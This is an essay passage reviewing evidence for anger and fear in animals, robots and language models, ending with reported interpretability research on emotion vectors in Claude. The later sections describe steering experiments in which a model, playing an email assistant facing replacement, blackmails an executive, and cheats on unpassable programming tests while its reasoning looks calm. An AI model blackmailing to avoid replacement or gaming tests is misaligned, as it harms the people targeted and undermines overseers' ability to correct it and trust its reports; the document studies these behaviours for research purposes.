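Serotonin also features in the best-known experiment on crayfish, which Pascal Fossat and colleagues published in 2014. They used an underwater maze shaped like a plus sign, with two dark arms and two lit ones. Crayfish prefer the dark, but unstressed crayfish also explored the lit arms. Crayfish that had received electric shocks kept avoiding the light after the shocks stopped, and had more serotonin in their brains. Injecting serotonin made unstressed crayfish avoid the light too. Chlordiazepoxide, another drug for human anxiety, stopped the avoidance in both groups.

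Fossat and colleagues called this behaviour "anxiety-like". According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, researchers use that suffix to avoid taking a position on whether the animal consciously experiences anything. The persistence and the effect in a maze that had nothing to do with the shocks are both good evidence of an organised state. The serotonin is weaker evidence that the state is anxiety, because the same chemical can accompany timid behaviour in one crustacean and bold behaviour in another. Anderson and Adolphs mention experiments in which lobsters, close relatives of crayfish, took on the posture of a dominant animal after an injection of serotonin and that of a subordinate after an injection of octopamine.

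The flies in these experiments were exposed to shadows and the crayfish to electric shocks, threats that they had no way to defeat. The experiments are evidence of lasting states that resemble fear or anxiety, but they don't test whether a threat the animals could defeat would have produced anger.

### The dark street and the fruit fly

Even an organised state may not count as "fear". In the 2019 dialogue on James's question of what an emotion is, the moderator, Leonard Mlodinow, asks Adolphs and Barrett to compare a woman who sees a threatening figure on a dark street with a fruit fly that meets a threat. Both walk faster and keep up the pace for several minutes after the threat has gone.

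Adolphs says that both exhibit fear. The woman's fear takes in much more information and interacts with more of her other mental states, and she can tell us about it, but he regards these as differences between two instances of the same kind of state.

Barrett replies that neither of them exhibits fear and that observers infer it. In her constructionist view, both brains used past occasions to plan the fast walking. The woman can draw on occasions that were similar only in what they meant for her, such as threats in broad daylight or ones she has read about. Barrett suspects that a fly can use only occasions that were physically similar. She worries that if we call both states fear, we will be too confident that research on flies can explain fear in people. Like LeDoux, she thinks this confusion may be one reason treatments for fear-related disorders have been disappointing.

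Experiments could test part of this disagreement. If a fly can group events only by their physical properties, it should respond differently to events that have little physically in common. In the wall-following experiments, taps, heat and electric shocks all had the same effect, so the fly's state doesn't depend on one type of stimulus. But hunger, which isn't a threat, also had that effect. The fly may be grouping events into good and bad, which is a broader category than fear. To show that it has a category specifically for threats, researchers would have to find a response that shadows, taps and shocks all produce but hunger and isolation don't.

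Adolphs has sometimes been less confident than he is in the dialogue. In 2014 he and Anderson declined to look for fear in flies, and in 2026 he writes that the rather stereotyped behaviour of insects lacks the full flexibility of mammalian emotion but points to building blocks from which emotions probably evolved. This more cautious position fits the evidence better. The shadow experiment supports a lasting threat state in flies, but doesn't show that the state can produce the range of actions that fear produces in a rat.

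### Defence at different distances

The psychologists Robert and Caroline Blanchard studied that range by walking towards wild rats in a corridor. A rat usually ran if it had a way out. Otherwise it froze and stayed frozen as the experimenter approached. At very close range it shrieked, bared its teeth and finally leapt at the experimenter.

Anderson and Adolphs cite the Blanchards' work in support of *predator imminence* theory, according to which an animal's defence depends on how close it is to being caught. Freezing helps it avoid detection, and running helps it avoid being trapped when the predator comes nearer. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) adds fighting to the sequence and describes freezing, fleeing and fighting as increasing levels of the same emotion.

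Two rats at the same distance from the experimenter behave differently if only one of them has an exit, so a single scale of intensity doesn't explain everything. Adolphs describes a circuit in mice in which neurons in the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, accumulate evidence of a threat, such as the growing shadow of a hawk. Neurons in the periaqueductal grey respond when that signal crosses a threshold. Whether the mouse freezes or runs depends on how near it is to a hiding place.

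The response also depends on what the animal is doing. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports that flies walking slowly when something looms over them are more likely to freeze than to flee. It also reports that flies, which normally prefer light, lose this preference and may begin to avoid light if researchers clip or glue their wings. Damage to other parts of the body doesn't have this effect. The likely reason is that a flightless fly in the light is easy prey.

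The clipped fly shows something like coping potential in a simple form, because its behaviour changes with its ability to escape. However, it had not been threatened, and it might be using a simple rule that links working wings to its response to light, without predicting how an encounter with a predator would end.

There are two reasons to think that the cornered rat's leap belongs to fear. The rat leaps only when its other ways of avoiding capture are no longer available, as we would expect if all of them had safety as their goal. It also attacks when its prospects are at their worst, which follows from the calculation for a cornered animal but makes little sense if attack is a sign that the rat expects to win.

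Attacks can also differ in where they are aimed. The Blanchards found that a resident rat driving out an intruder bites mainly at the intruder's back, while a rat defending itself lunges at its attacker's face. Adolphs reports that one part of the periaqueductal grey is associated with defence against predators and a neighbouring part with defence against members of the same species. So a rat's responses to a cat and to a stronger rat may be two different states, even though we would call both of them fear.

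Barrett objects to reading fear or anger into an attack for the same reason as reading fear into an animal's stillness, and the criticism is fair when researchers count only attacks. A researcher in The Transmitter's discussion similarly warns that aggression and predation can look alike but come from different mental states. A cat that pounces on a mouse needn't be angry with it. But researchers can also record where an animal bites, what happened just before it attacked, and whether it leaves or gives chase once it can escape. Together, these observations are much better evidence than the attack alone.

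The work on defence is strong evidence of an organised state. It varies distance and exits, which affect how likely the rat is to be caught, so it comes close to varying the expected outcome. But in these experiments the rat switches from one form of defence to another. To find a change from anger to fear, we have to look at contests that the animal might reasonably expect to win.

### Rivals, victories and defeats

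In 1978 Nick Davies and Tim Halliday changed only how strong an opponent seemed. A male common toad clings to a female's back until she spawns, and other males try to push him off. Large males have deeper croaks than small ones. Davies and Halliday silenced males holding females and played recorded croaks through a loudspeaker beside them. Rivals attacked silenced males of the same size less often when the croaks were deep.

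This is very close to the experiment that is missing for people, because the prize and the opponent stayed the same and only the apparent odds changed. It shows that expecting a harder fight makes a toad less willing to start one, but not that the toad was afraid. A rival that hears a deep croak may go and look for another female without being afraid. To establish fear, Davies and Halliday would have needed to find a lasting effect on the toad's later behaviour, such as hiding or reacting more strongly to a passing shadow.

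Male mice learn much about a rival by smell, and their contests escalate from sniffing to mounting the other male to assert dominance, and then to biting. Anderson and Adolphs note that the steps from mild to severe aggression are more stereotyped in crickets than in flies. Escalating in steps gives each animal a chance to withdraw before it is badly hurt.

In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to fight its next opponent, and one that has just lost is less likely to, even if the next opponent is a stranger. Differences in fighting ability don't fully explain this. The effects remain when researchers give some animals a much weaker first opponent and others a much stronger one, so that the outcome has little to do with the animal's own ability. The effect of losing usually lasts longer than the effect of winning.

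If animals estimated their chances of winning from experience, we would expect *winner* and *loser effects*. A defeat is evidence that an animal is a poor fighter, so it should make the animal less willing to fight. A beaten cricket normally avoids other males for hours, but in 2000 Hans Hofmann and Paul Stevenson reported that it soon became willing to fight again if they made it fly. Flying gave it no new evidence about its strength compared with its rival's. The loser effect in crickets therefore seems to involve an emotion-like state that an unrelated activity can reset, and not only a stored estimate of fighting ability.

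A 2017 experiment on crayfish by Fossat's group came closer to connecting defeat with fear. The group let pairs of crayfish fight in a small tank until one gave up. Winners often kept attacking the losers, which couldn't escape, and these losers developed the same anxiety-like behaviour as the crayfish that had received shocks. So losing a contest can lead to a lasting state that affects behaviour outside it.

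It is still uncertain whether losing itself made the crayfish anxious. The losers had also suffered repeated attacks with no escape, which could have made them anxious even if they had never expected to win. The example of the thief with a knife has the same problem, because poor odds and danger occur together. An experimenter could separate them by removing some winners as soon as the fight was decided. If the losers of those fights avoided other crayfish but explored the lit arms normally, defeat alone would have made them unwilling to fight but not anxious.

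### A lasting state of aggression in mice

The best animal candidate for anger comes from a small area at the base of the mouse brain, the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that silencing this area stops male mice from attacking one another, and that activating it with light makes them attack females and even inanimate objects, which they normally leave alone.

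Those experiments show that the area can cause attacks, but not that it holds a lasting state. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for one in recordings from six male mice. Each mouse was in its own cage when another male arrived, and a tiny microscope on its head recorded the activity of individual neurons. Few neurons were active only during attacks, so Nair and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the activity of all the neurons together, without using any data on what the mouse was doing.

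One pattern in the model faded much more slowly than the others, with a time constant of more than 100 seconds. A signal with a time constant of 100 seconds keeps about 95 per cent of its strength over a five-second pause and about 37 per cent after 100 seconds, so it can persist from one attack to the next. Attacks lasted about 5 seconds on average, while the period of brain activity in which they were likely lasted about 80 seconds.

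The pattern was also stronger during more aggressive behaviour. On a scale with a maximum of 1, its strength averaged 0.30 while the mouse was sniffing the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attacks. After the researchers removed the intruder, the pattern faded over tens of seconds.

Nair and colleagues call this a *line attractor*. It works like a level gutter with a ball in it. The ball rolls back down if pushed up the side, but stays where it is left if pushed along the gutter. In the mice, the ball's position along the gutter would correspond to how aggressive the mouse is, and the gutter is slightly tilted, so the ball slowly returns to its starting point. When a second intruder arrived, activity briefly left the line, then returned to almost the same place.

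Among 14 mice, those whose signal faded more slowly spent more time attacking, and the rate of fading accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in attack time. The link is surprisingly strong, but it could run in either direction, because frequent fighting might make the signal last longer.

Recordings also couldn't show whether the area was maintaining the signal or receiving it from elsewhere. To find out, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, controlled individual neurons with light. This required holding the mouse's head still, which prevented it from fighting, so it watched another mouse attack an intruder. In mice that were free to move, the team had found that about 70 per cent of the neurons contributing to the slow pattern did so both when the mouse fought and when it watched.

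After removing the other mice, the researchers switched on five of the neurons that contributed most to the slow pattern, for two seconds at a time with 20-second gaps. In eight mice, activity rose with each pulse until it levelled off after the third, and it stayed above its starting level between pulses. When the researchers switched on five neurons from a faster pattern, activity rose briefly and then returned to its starting level. Mice in which the slow-pattern neurons influenced one another more strongly also had signals that faded more slowly.

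This is good evidence that the area can sustain the signal without an opponent, but weaker evidence that the mice were in an aggressive state. They had only watched a fight, and stimulating the neurons caused no obvious change in their behaviour, although having their heads held still limited what they could do. Earlier work gives some support for an aggressive state, because reactivating neurons in this area that respond to watching a fight can make a freely moving mouse attack.

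The slow pattern passes the tests of persistence and scaling more convincingly than almost anything else in this field, but it isn't unique to aggression. Nair and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same area when males mated, though it involved mostly different neurons, and *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports one in females. Slow fading may be how this part of the brain keeps any social drive going through interruptions. The state is aggressive because of which neurons are active and what the mouse does as their activity rises.

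A male that escalates against an intruder in its own cage fits the simple claim's description of anger quite well. But neither study tested whether the mouse's chance of winning affected its aggression. In the 2024 study, the researchers housed the intruders in groups to make them less aggressive and chose the experimental mice because they attacked other males, so the experimental mice had good reason to expect to win.

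The missing test could use opponents that the resident would probably lose to. Nair and colleagues mention that winning a series of fights strengthens connections in this area. They also mention nearby neurons that maintain defensive behaviour, and a separate area, the anterior hypothalamic nucleus, that can promote defensive attack. Researchers could record from all three while the same mouse met a weak intruder one day and a strong one the next. If the simple claim is right, the strong intruder should produce less activity in the aggressive area and more in the defensive ones. If both kinds of activity rose together, the mouse would be more like someone who is both furious with a man holding a knife and terrified of him.

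## Robots and language models

Researchers who find a lasting state in a mouse still have to work out its function, whereas an engineer can start with what a robot has to do and ask whether anything like an emotion would help. In *Emotions* (2004), Arbib and Fellous used the engineer's approach to describe emotion in a way that doesn't depend on a brain or an evolutionary history.

Nobody has a criterion for saying that a robot has feelings, so this account leaves them out and considers two functions of emotions. Emotions communicate, as a scream does, and they organise behaviour by changing what a creature attends to, learns and does. A robot called Kismet communicated emotional states to people through its face, gaze and voice, but a machine's smile may have no connection to the rest of its behaviour. A robot that never meets anyone has no use for a smile, though it might still need a way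 to switch quickly to a more urgent task.

Arbib and Fellous base their suggestion on a 1969 model of part of the brainstem. In the model, a stack of modules exchange signals until they converge on a general mode, such as fighting, fleeing or feeding, and the animal chooses a specific action only after that. A fleeing cat, for example, still has to decide whether to take a mouse with it, and whether to climb a tree or go round it. Choosing the mode first speeds up the decision by ruling out most actions, but it may rule out the best one. Arbib and Fellous liken motivation to the biases that favour one mode over another, and emotion to the way those biases interact with slower, more careful evaluation.

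This resembles Scarantino's idea that an emotion gives priority to a goal that many actions could serve, which doesn't require neurons. But animals have to feed themselves and reproduce, whereas a robot usually has a reliable power supply, and factories make more robots. Arbib and Fellous therefore define a robot's way of life by its tasks. If a robot could be angry, we should expect it to get angry when its work is obstructed rather than when food is stolen.

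### A robot that runs away

In *Fear* (2005), Herrera and Moffat simulated a small prey robot in a walled space with a predator robot and a cylinder that marked a safe area. The prey's eight infrared sensors gave similar readings for a wall, the cylinder and the predator, so it could tell them apart only by how the readings changed over time.

To help it, Herrera and Moffat added a signal, *E*. For a single sensor, the rule is:

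*E* = 0.6 × (previous *E* + current reading × previous reading / 2)

If the predator follows so closely that the sensor reads 1 at every step, *E* rises to 0.3, then 0.48, and levels off at 0.75. Near the cylinder, the prey tends to bounce back and forth, so the sensor might read 1, then 0, then 1 again. One of any two successive readings is then 0, so *E* stays at 0. After a chase, *E* falls by 40 per cent at each step, much like the leaky bucket model of the flies' response to shadows.

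Herrera and Moffat fed *E* into the prey's neural network and let simulated evolution adjust its connections, favouring prey that avoided capture and stayed near the cylinder. They then set thresholds for naming the prey's emotions. A high *E* counted as "fear" if the prey was moving fast and as "joy" if it was moving slowly, while a low *E* counted as "desire". The label was "fear" 73 per cent of the time when only the predator was nearby, and "joy" 88 per cent of the time when only the cylinder was.

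The prey evolved to escape, but the researchers added the label "fear", which had no effect on the prey's behaviour. The label also depends on speed, so the prey counts as afraid partly because it is running, which fits James's view that fear follows from running away. *E* is a better candidate for a functional state because it outlasts its cause and affects what the prey does. Even with *E*, the prey is little more than one of Braitenberg's vehicles.

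The simulation can't test the simple claim because its prey can flee but not fight. It does include a crude form of coping potential. If *E* is so high that the situation counts as unchangeable, the label switches from "fear" to "distress". To add anger, an experimenter could give the prey a weapon and let it meet weak and strong rivals for the same cylinder. If the prey evolved to attack weak rivals and flee from strong ones, the experimenter could then look for lasting states behind the two responses.

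### Hinton on angry machines

The Decoder's *AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI has or will have emotions* reports a talk by Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to make today's AI possible. Hinton said machines could well have feelings. He said they wouldn't have pain unless we wanted them to, but "things like frustration and anger, I don't see why they shouldn't have those".

Hinton argues that when people say what they feel, they are describing something they might do, to tell others what state they are in. He admits that this definition is unpopular among philosophers. For example, someone who says "I feel like punching Gary on the nose" is telling others that they are angry. Machines can make such statements, so Hinton sees no reason to deny that they have feelings, and he thinks they probably have some already.

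In motivational theories, anger is the inclination to punch Gary. But a machine can produce the sentence without the inclination. Block's machine could look it up in a list, and a language model could write it because people often do. The Decoder makes a similar objection and adds that no instrument can measure consciousness, so nobody could confirm that the machine feels anything. But researchers can look inside a machine to see whether a state resembling anger affects what it does.

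### How researchers found emotion vectors in Claude

A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict the next word in text, most of it written by people. Its developers then train it to answer questions as an assistant. An angry customer and a contented one write different things, so a model that represents their emotions can predict their words better. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They worked in four steps:

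1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. For each word, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech, thoughts and circumstances, without naming it.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute for each word. They then averaged the activations over the 1,200 stories for each emotion.
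4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The result is an *emotion vector*, a list of numbers describing how the model's activity in stories about one emotion, such as anger, differs from its activity in emotional stories generally. Suppose a model had only two activations, and they averaged 5 and 2 in angry stories but 4 and 4 across all the emotional stories. The "angry" vector would be +1 and −2. Researchers can measure how closely the model's activity matches a vector at any point in a text. They can also *steer* the model by adding some of the vector to its activity as it runs.

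Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested whether the vectors responded to more than emotional words, using prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user reports taking a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Only the number had changed, so the model must have been responding to what the dose meant.

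### Desperation, calm and anger

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the team used a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. In one scenario, they steered the model with an amount of each vector equal to 5 per cent of the typical size of its activity:

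| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions don't always make the model behave worse. Strengthening "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 2.5 per cent, after which blackmail declined. At 10 per cent, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with.

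The team found similar effects on cheating. They gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they weakened "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it. In one run with "desperate" strengthened, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. In Arbib and Fellous's terms, the state affected the organisation of behaviour but not communication.

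Steering can show that a vector affects behaviour, but not how much it does so normally. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also compared six versions of the blackmail scenario without steering. Versions with more "desperate" activity tended to produce more blackmail, which makes it more likely that the vector normally contributes. The researchers say that many other factors must also be involved.

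*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering also changed behaviour in smaller models, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns). But it made one model start writing in Chinese and another produce emoji, so steering may change more than the intended emotion. The vectors for opposite emotions, such as "happy" and "sad", were also less distinct than in Claude. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports steering three larger models towards eight emotions, including anger and fear. Stronger steering made the emotion more noticeable in the text, which is evidence about how the models express emotions rather than how their behaviour is organised.

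Sofroniew and colleagues think models acquire most of these representations by learning to predict human writing, before they are trained as assistants. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) studies a model at that earlier stage.

### What the states might be for

In The Transmitter's article *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares functional emotion to a laptop's memory. We say a laptop has memory because it can store and retrieve things, without supposing that it experiences anything. Rust calls Claude's states "emotion equivalents" and thinks they help it solve problems. In one long programming session, for example, the "desperate" state became active when Claude noticed how much of its computing budget it had used, and Claude then decided to be efficient.

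This is only one session, and the vector may have accompanied the decision without causing it. The steering experiments are better evidence that the vector affects behaviour, but the effects were cheating and blackmail, which hardly suggest that the state is useful. Rust accepts that the state can do harm as well as good, as human emotions can.

The answer is different under the historical sense of function. If training produced the "desperate" vector because it helped the model predict what desperate people write, then that is its function, and its effect on Alex's emails may be a by-product. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that later training could have adapted the vectors to guide the assistant. They found that this training made the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful" and "spiteful" vectors less active, but they did not show that these changes helped Claude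 do its job.

Rust also thinks the results suggest that something like emotion doesn't require feeling, because there is no evidence that Claude feels anything. But a lack of evidence for feelings doesn't show that Claude has none, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave the question open.

### Does the assistant stay in an emotional state?

Of the four tests for an emotion-like state, persistence is the hardest for Claude to pass. Its emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words it is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a sad scene, the "sad" vector becomes active, and it may fade when the story ends. The same vector can represent the sadness of the user, a fictional character or the assistant, so its activity doesn't mean that the assistant is sad.

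Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state tied to one character. They generated dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but often hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. On ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier might have learned quirks of the dialogues. They found no clear evidence of a lasting emotional state in the assistant, but say their methods could have missed one.

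The model may be able to manage without a lasting emotional state, because a mechanism called *attention* lets it draw on what it computed for earlier words. Similarly, a man who forgot his anger within a second could still write a reply to an insulting letter that was angry from beginning to end, if he reread the letter before writing each word. In one experiment, the team gave the model a text that described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each of them again. When the text returned to a friend it had described as calm, the model's representation of "calm" became active again in its later layers.

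Sofroniew and colleagues question whether persistence is a fair requirement for a system that can recall things this way. The difference may not matter for predicting what the system will do next. But if you took the letter away, the man would calm down at once, whereas most angry people would not. Researchers could run the same test on a model by deleting an insult from the conversation, along with everything the model had computed from it. If the model still behaved differently with only neutral text remaining, something other than rereading the insult would have to explain it.

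### Attention, speed and motivation

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, deny that Claude has functional emotions. In their view, emotions interpret situations and then reorganise how a system responds, and they think Claude does something like the first but not the second. They don't object that Claude lacks feelings or a body, since they think a group of people can be collectively afraid if a threat narrows the group's attention and speeds up its decisions.

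They also suspect that Claude's consistent vectors are only learned concepts, because brain studies have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion. This is not a strong objection. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and single episodes may differ from it a great deal. And if a crowd can be afraid without a brain of its own, it is unclear why a machine's fear has to vary in the way a brain's does.

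Their objection about reorganisation is more serious. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their priorities change. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of fear, and they say that Claude's emotion vectors produce none of them. The evidence differs for each change.

A language model passes every word through the same series of layers, so fear can't make it produce a word in fewer steps. But it can write pages of reasoning before it acts, or almost none, so fear might still affect how soon it acts. Researchers could test this by strengthening the model's internal representation of "afraid" and counting how many words it writes before deciding.

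The model's fixed design doesn't settle whether an emotion can narrow its attention. The earlier words it draws on depend on its current activity, so adding an emotion vector might make it concentrate on a threat. Goldenberg and Gross object that the experiments measured what Claude produced, not how it processed information. Narrowed attention is therefore untested, but it hasn't been ruled out.

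Some evidence on motivation counts against them. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and rated its preferences on the Elo scale used in chess. When they added "hostile" while the model read about an activity, that activity's rating fell by 303 points on average. On the usual chess scale, if the choice had been even before, the model would now pick that activity about 15 per cent of the time. Adding "blissful" raised ratings by 212 points.

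Goldenberg and Gross could reply that many things in a prompt change a model's choices, and most of them aren't emotions. To answer that, researchers would need to show that a vector makes the model pursue one goal by whatever means are available. The "desperate" vector led to blackmail in one setting and cheating in another, and both look like ways out of a situation with no good options. Researchers could test this better by blocking one way out and checking whether the model tries another.

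### From an emotion to a character

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes a position between these two. Zare accepts that steering shows the vectors have real effects, but thinks a full emotion also needs coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act. Zare also points out that an emotion can't be accurate in the way a belief can. The closest equivalent is being appropriate to the situation, for example being angry with the right person and to the right degree.

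Following Aristotle, Zare thinks that judging this requires an account of character, meaning a stable set of emotional dispositions. To have a character, a machine would need something like a body to regulate, so that events matter to it. It would also need enough continuity for its emotions to form a history, and a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

A creature can probably have an emotion without meeting all of these conditions. Someone with severe amnesia can be furious with a thief, even if they won't remember the episode. But the simple claim still needs part of Zare's first condition, because a system can't win or lose if nothing matters to it.

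### What a model could guard or lose

An insult is an obvious candidate for a boundary violation, so Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts that attacked the AI with prompts about injustice to other people. The model openly expressed a negative reaction when a user described guards withholding water from refugees. But it usually answered calmly when a user called it useless or threatened to have it shut down, and "angry" did not become active in its reply.

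A different vector, which the team calls "anger deflection", did become active. They had derived it from dialogues in which a character had reason to be angry but didn't show it. Strengthening this kind of vector typically made characters deny their emotions and had little or no effect on blackmail. It therefore seems to represent keeping anger out of one's words, which is possible without being angry, so its activity doesn't show that Claude was secretly angry.

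In these tests, Claude resembles someone who is indignant about wrongs to others but doesn't take offence at insults. The "angry" representation was also active while Claude considered a request to get more money out of young, poor gamblers. Training may have made Claude slow to show offence, or it may have no boundary that an insult violates.

To show that a model has a boundary, we would need signs that it treats something as its own before anyone intrudes, as a dog does when it lies across a bone. A model's parameters look most like a body, but ordinary conversation doesn't change them, and they remain in storage when a company switches the model off. When a model works as an agent, its files and its task are better candidates. We could check whether, without being told to, it makes backups or asks other programs to keep out.

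A defeat would then be a lasting failure to protect the files or finish the task. Losing an argument with a user wouldn't normally count, just as losing a game doesn't harm a chess program. The blackmail scenario is closer to a real defeat, because Alex has only minutes left to pursue its goals. Like a cornered dog, Alex may do best to attack even at poor odds. That would fit the high activity of "desperate" as Alex plans the blackmail. But a company that replaces its own software hasn't clearly taken anything that belongs to Alex.

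Alex is also a character, like a blackmailer in a novel, but Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model does its work by playing a character, so the character's emotions help determine what it does. If Alex had access to a real email account, a real executive would receive the threat. That is a good reason to take the character's anger or desperation seriously as a cause of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model itself has anything to lose.

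### Keeping the offence and changing the odds

Two of the team's prompts seem to fit the simple claim. "Angry" is active when a user says a coworker took credit for their work, and "afraid" is active when a user says someone is breaking into their flat and their phone is almost dead. Both users have suffered an intrusion, and the second has much less chance of stopping it. But the second user is also in danger, and the offences are completely different.

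None of these experiments varies the victim's chance of winning while keeping the offence the same. The Tylenol prompts could be adapted to do this. A user could write that a landlord has kept a $1,500 deposit without giving a reason, and that tenants win such cases 5, 50 or 95 times out of 100. Researchers would measure "angry", "afraid" and "sad" just before the model replied. Some prompts should instead state how often landlords win, to check that the model isn't just responding to large numbers. In others, the landlord should threaten violence, so that danger varies separately from the odds of winning.

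The simple claim predicts, as it does for the proposed bargaining game, that poor odds will reduce "angry" and increase "afraid" even without a threat. But under Smith and Lazarus's account of lost hope, poor odds might mainly increase "sad".

A positive result would show that the model has learned the association between power and anger in people's writing about disputes. This would mostly be evidence about the writers, much like answers to a questionnaire in which people predict how angry they would be. The model's activity might also represent the user's fear, or the assistant's concern for the user.

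To test the model's own behaviour, researchers would have to make it the victim. In one possible test, a second program would keep overwriting files the model has to maintain. The model could complain to a supervisor, who upholds either 5 or 95 per cent of complaints, or move its work somewhere safe. In half of the runs, the second program could also get the model's whole task cancelled. Researchers would record the vectors and the model's actions.

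A model that complained when it was likely to win and moved its files when it wasn't might just be planning well. To test whether an emotion vector was involved, researchers could weaken the "angry" vector and check whether the model's chances of winning then affected its behaviour less. They could also remove the second program and give the model an unrelated job. If the model then treated a harmless request from a third program as another intrusion, good planning would not explain this well.
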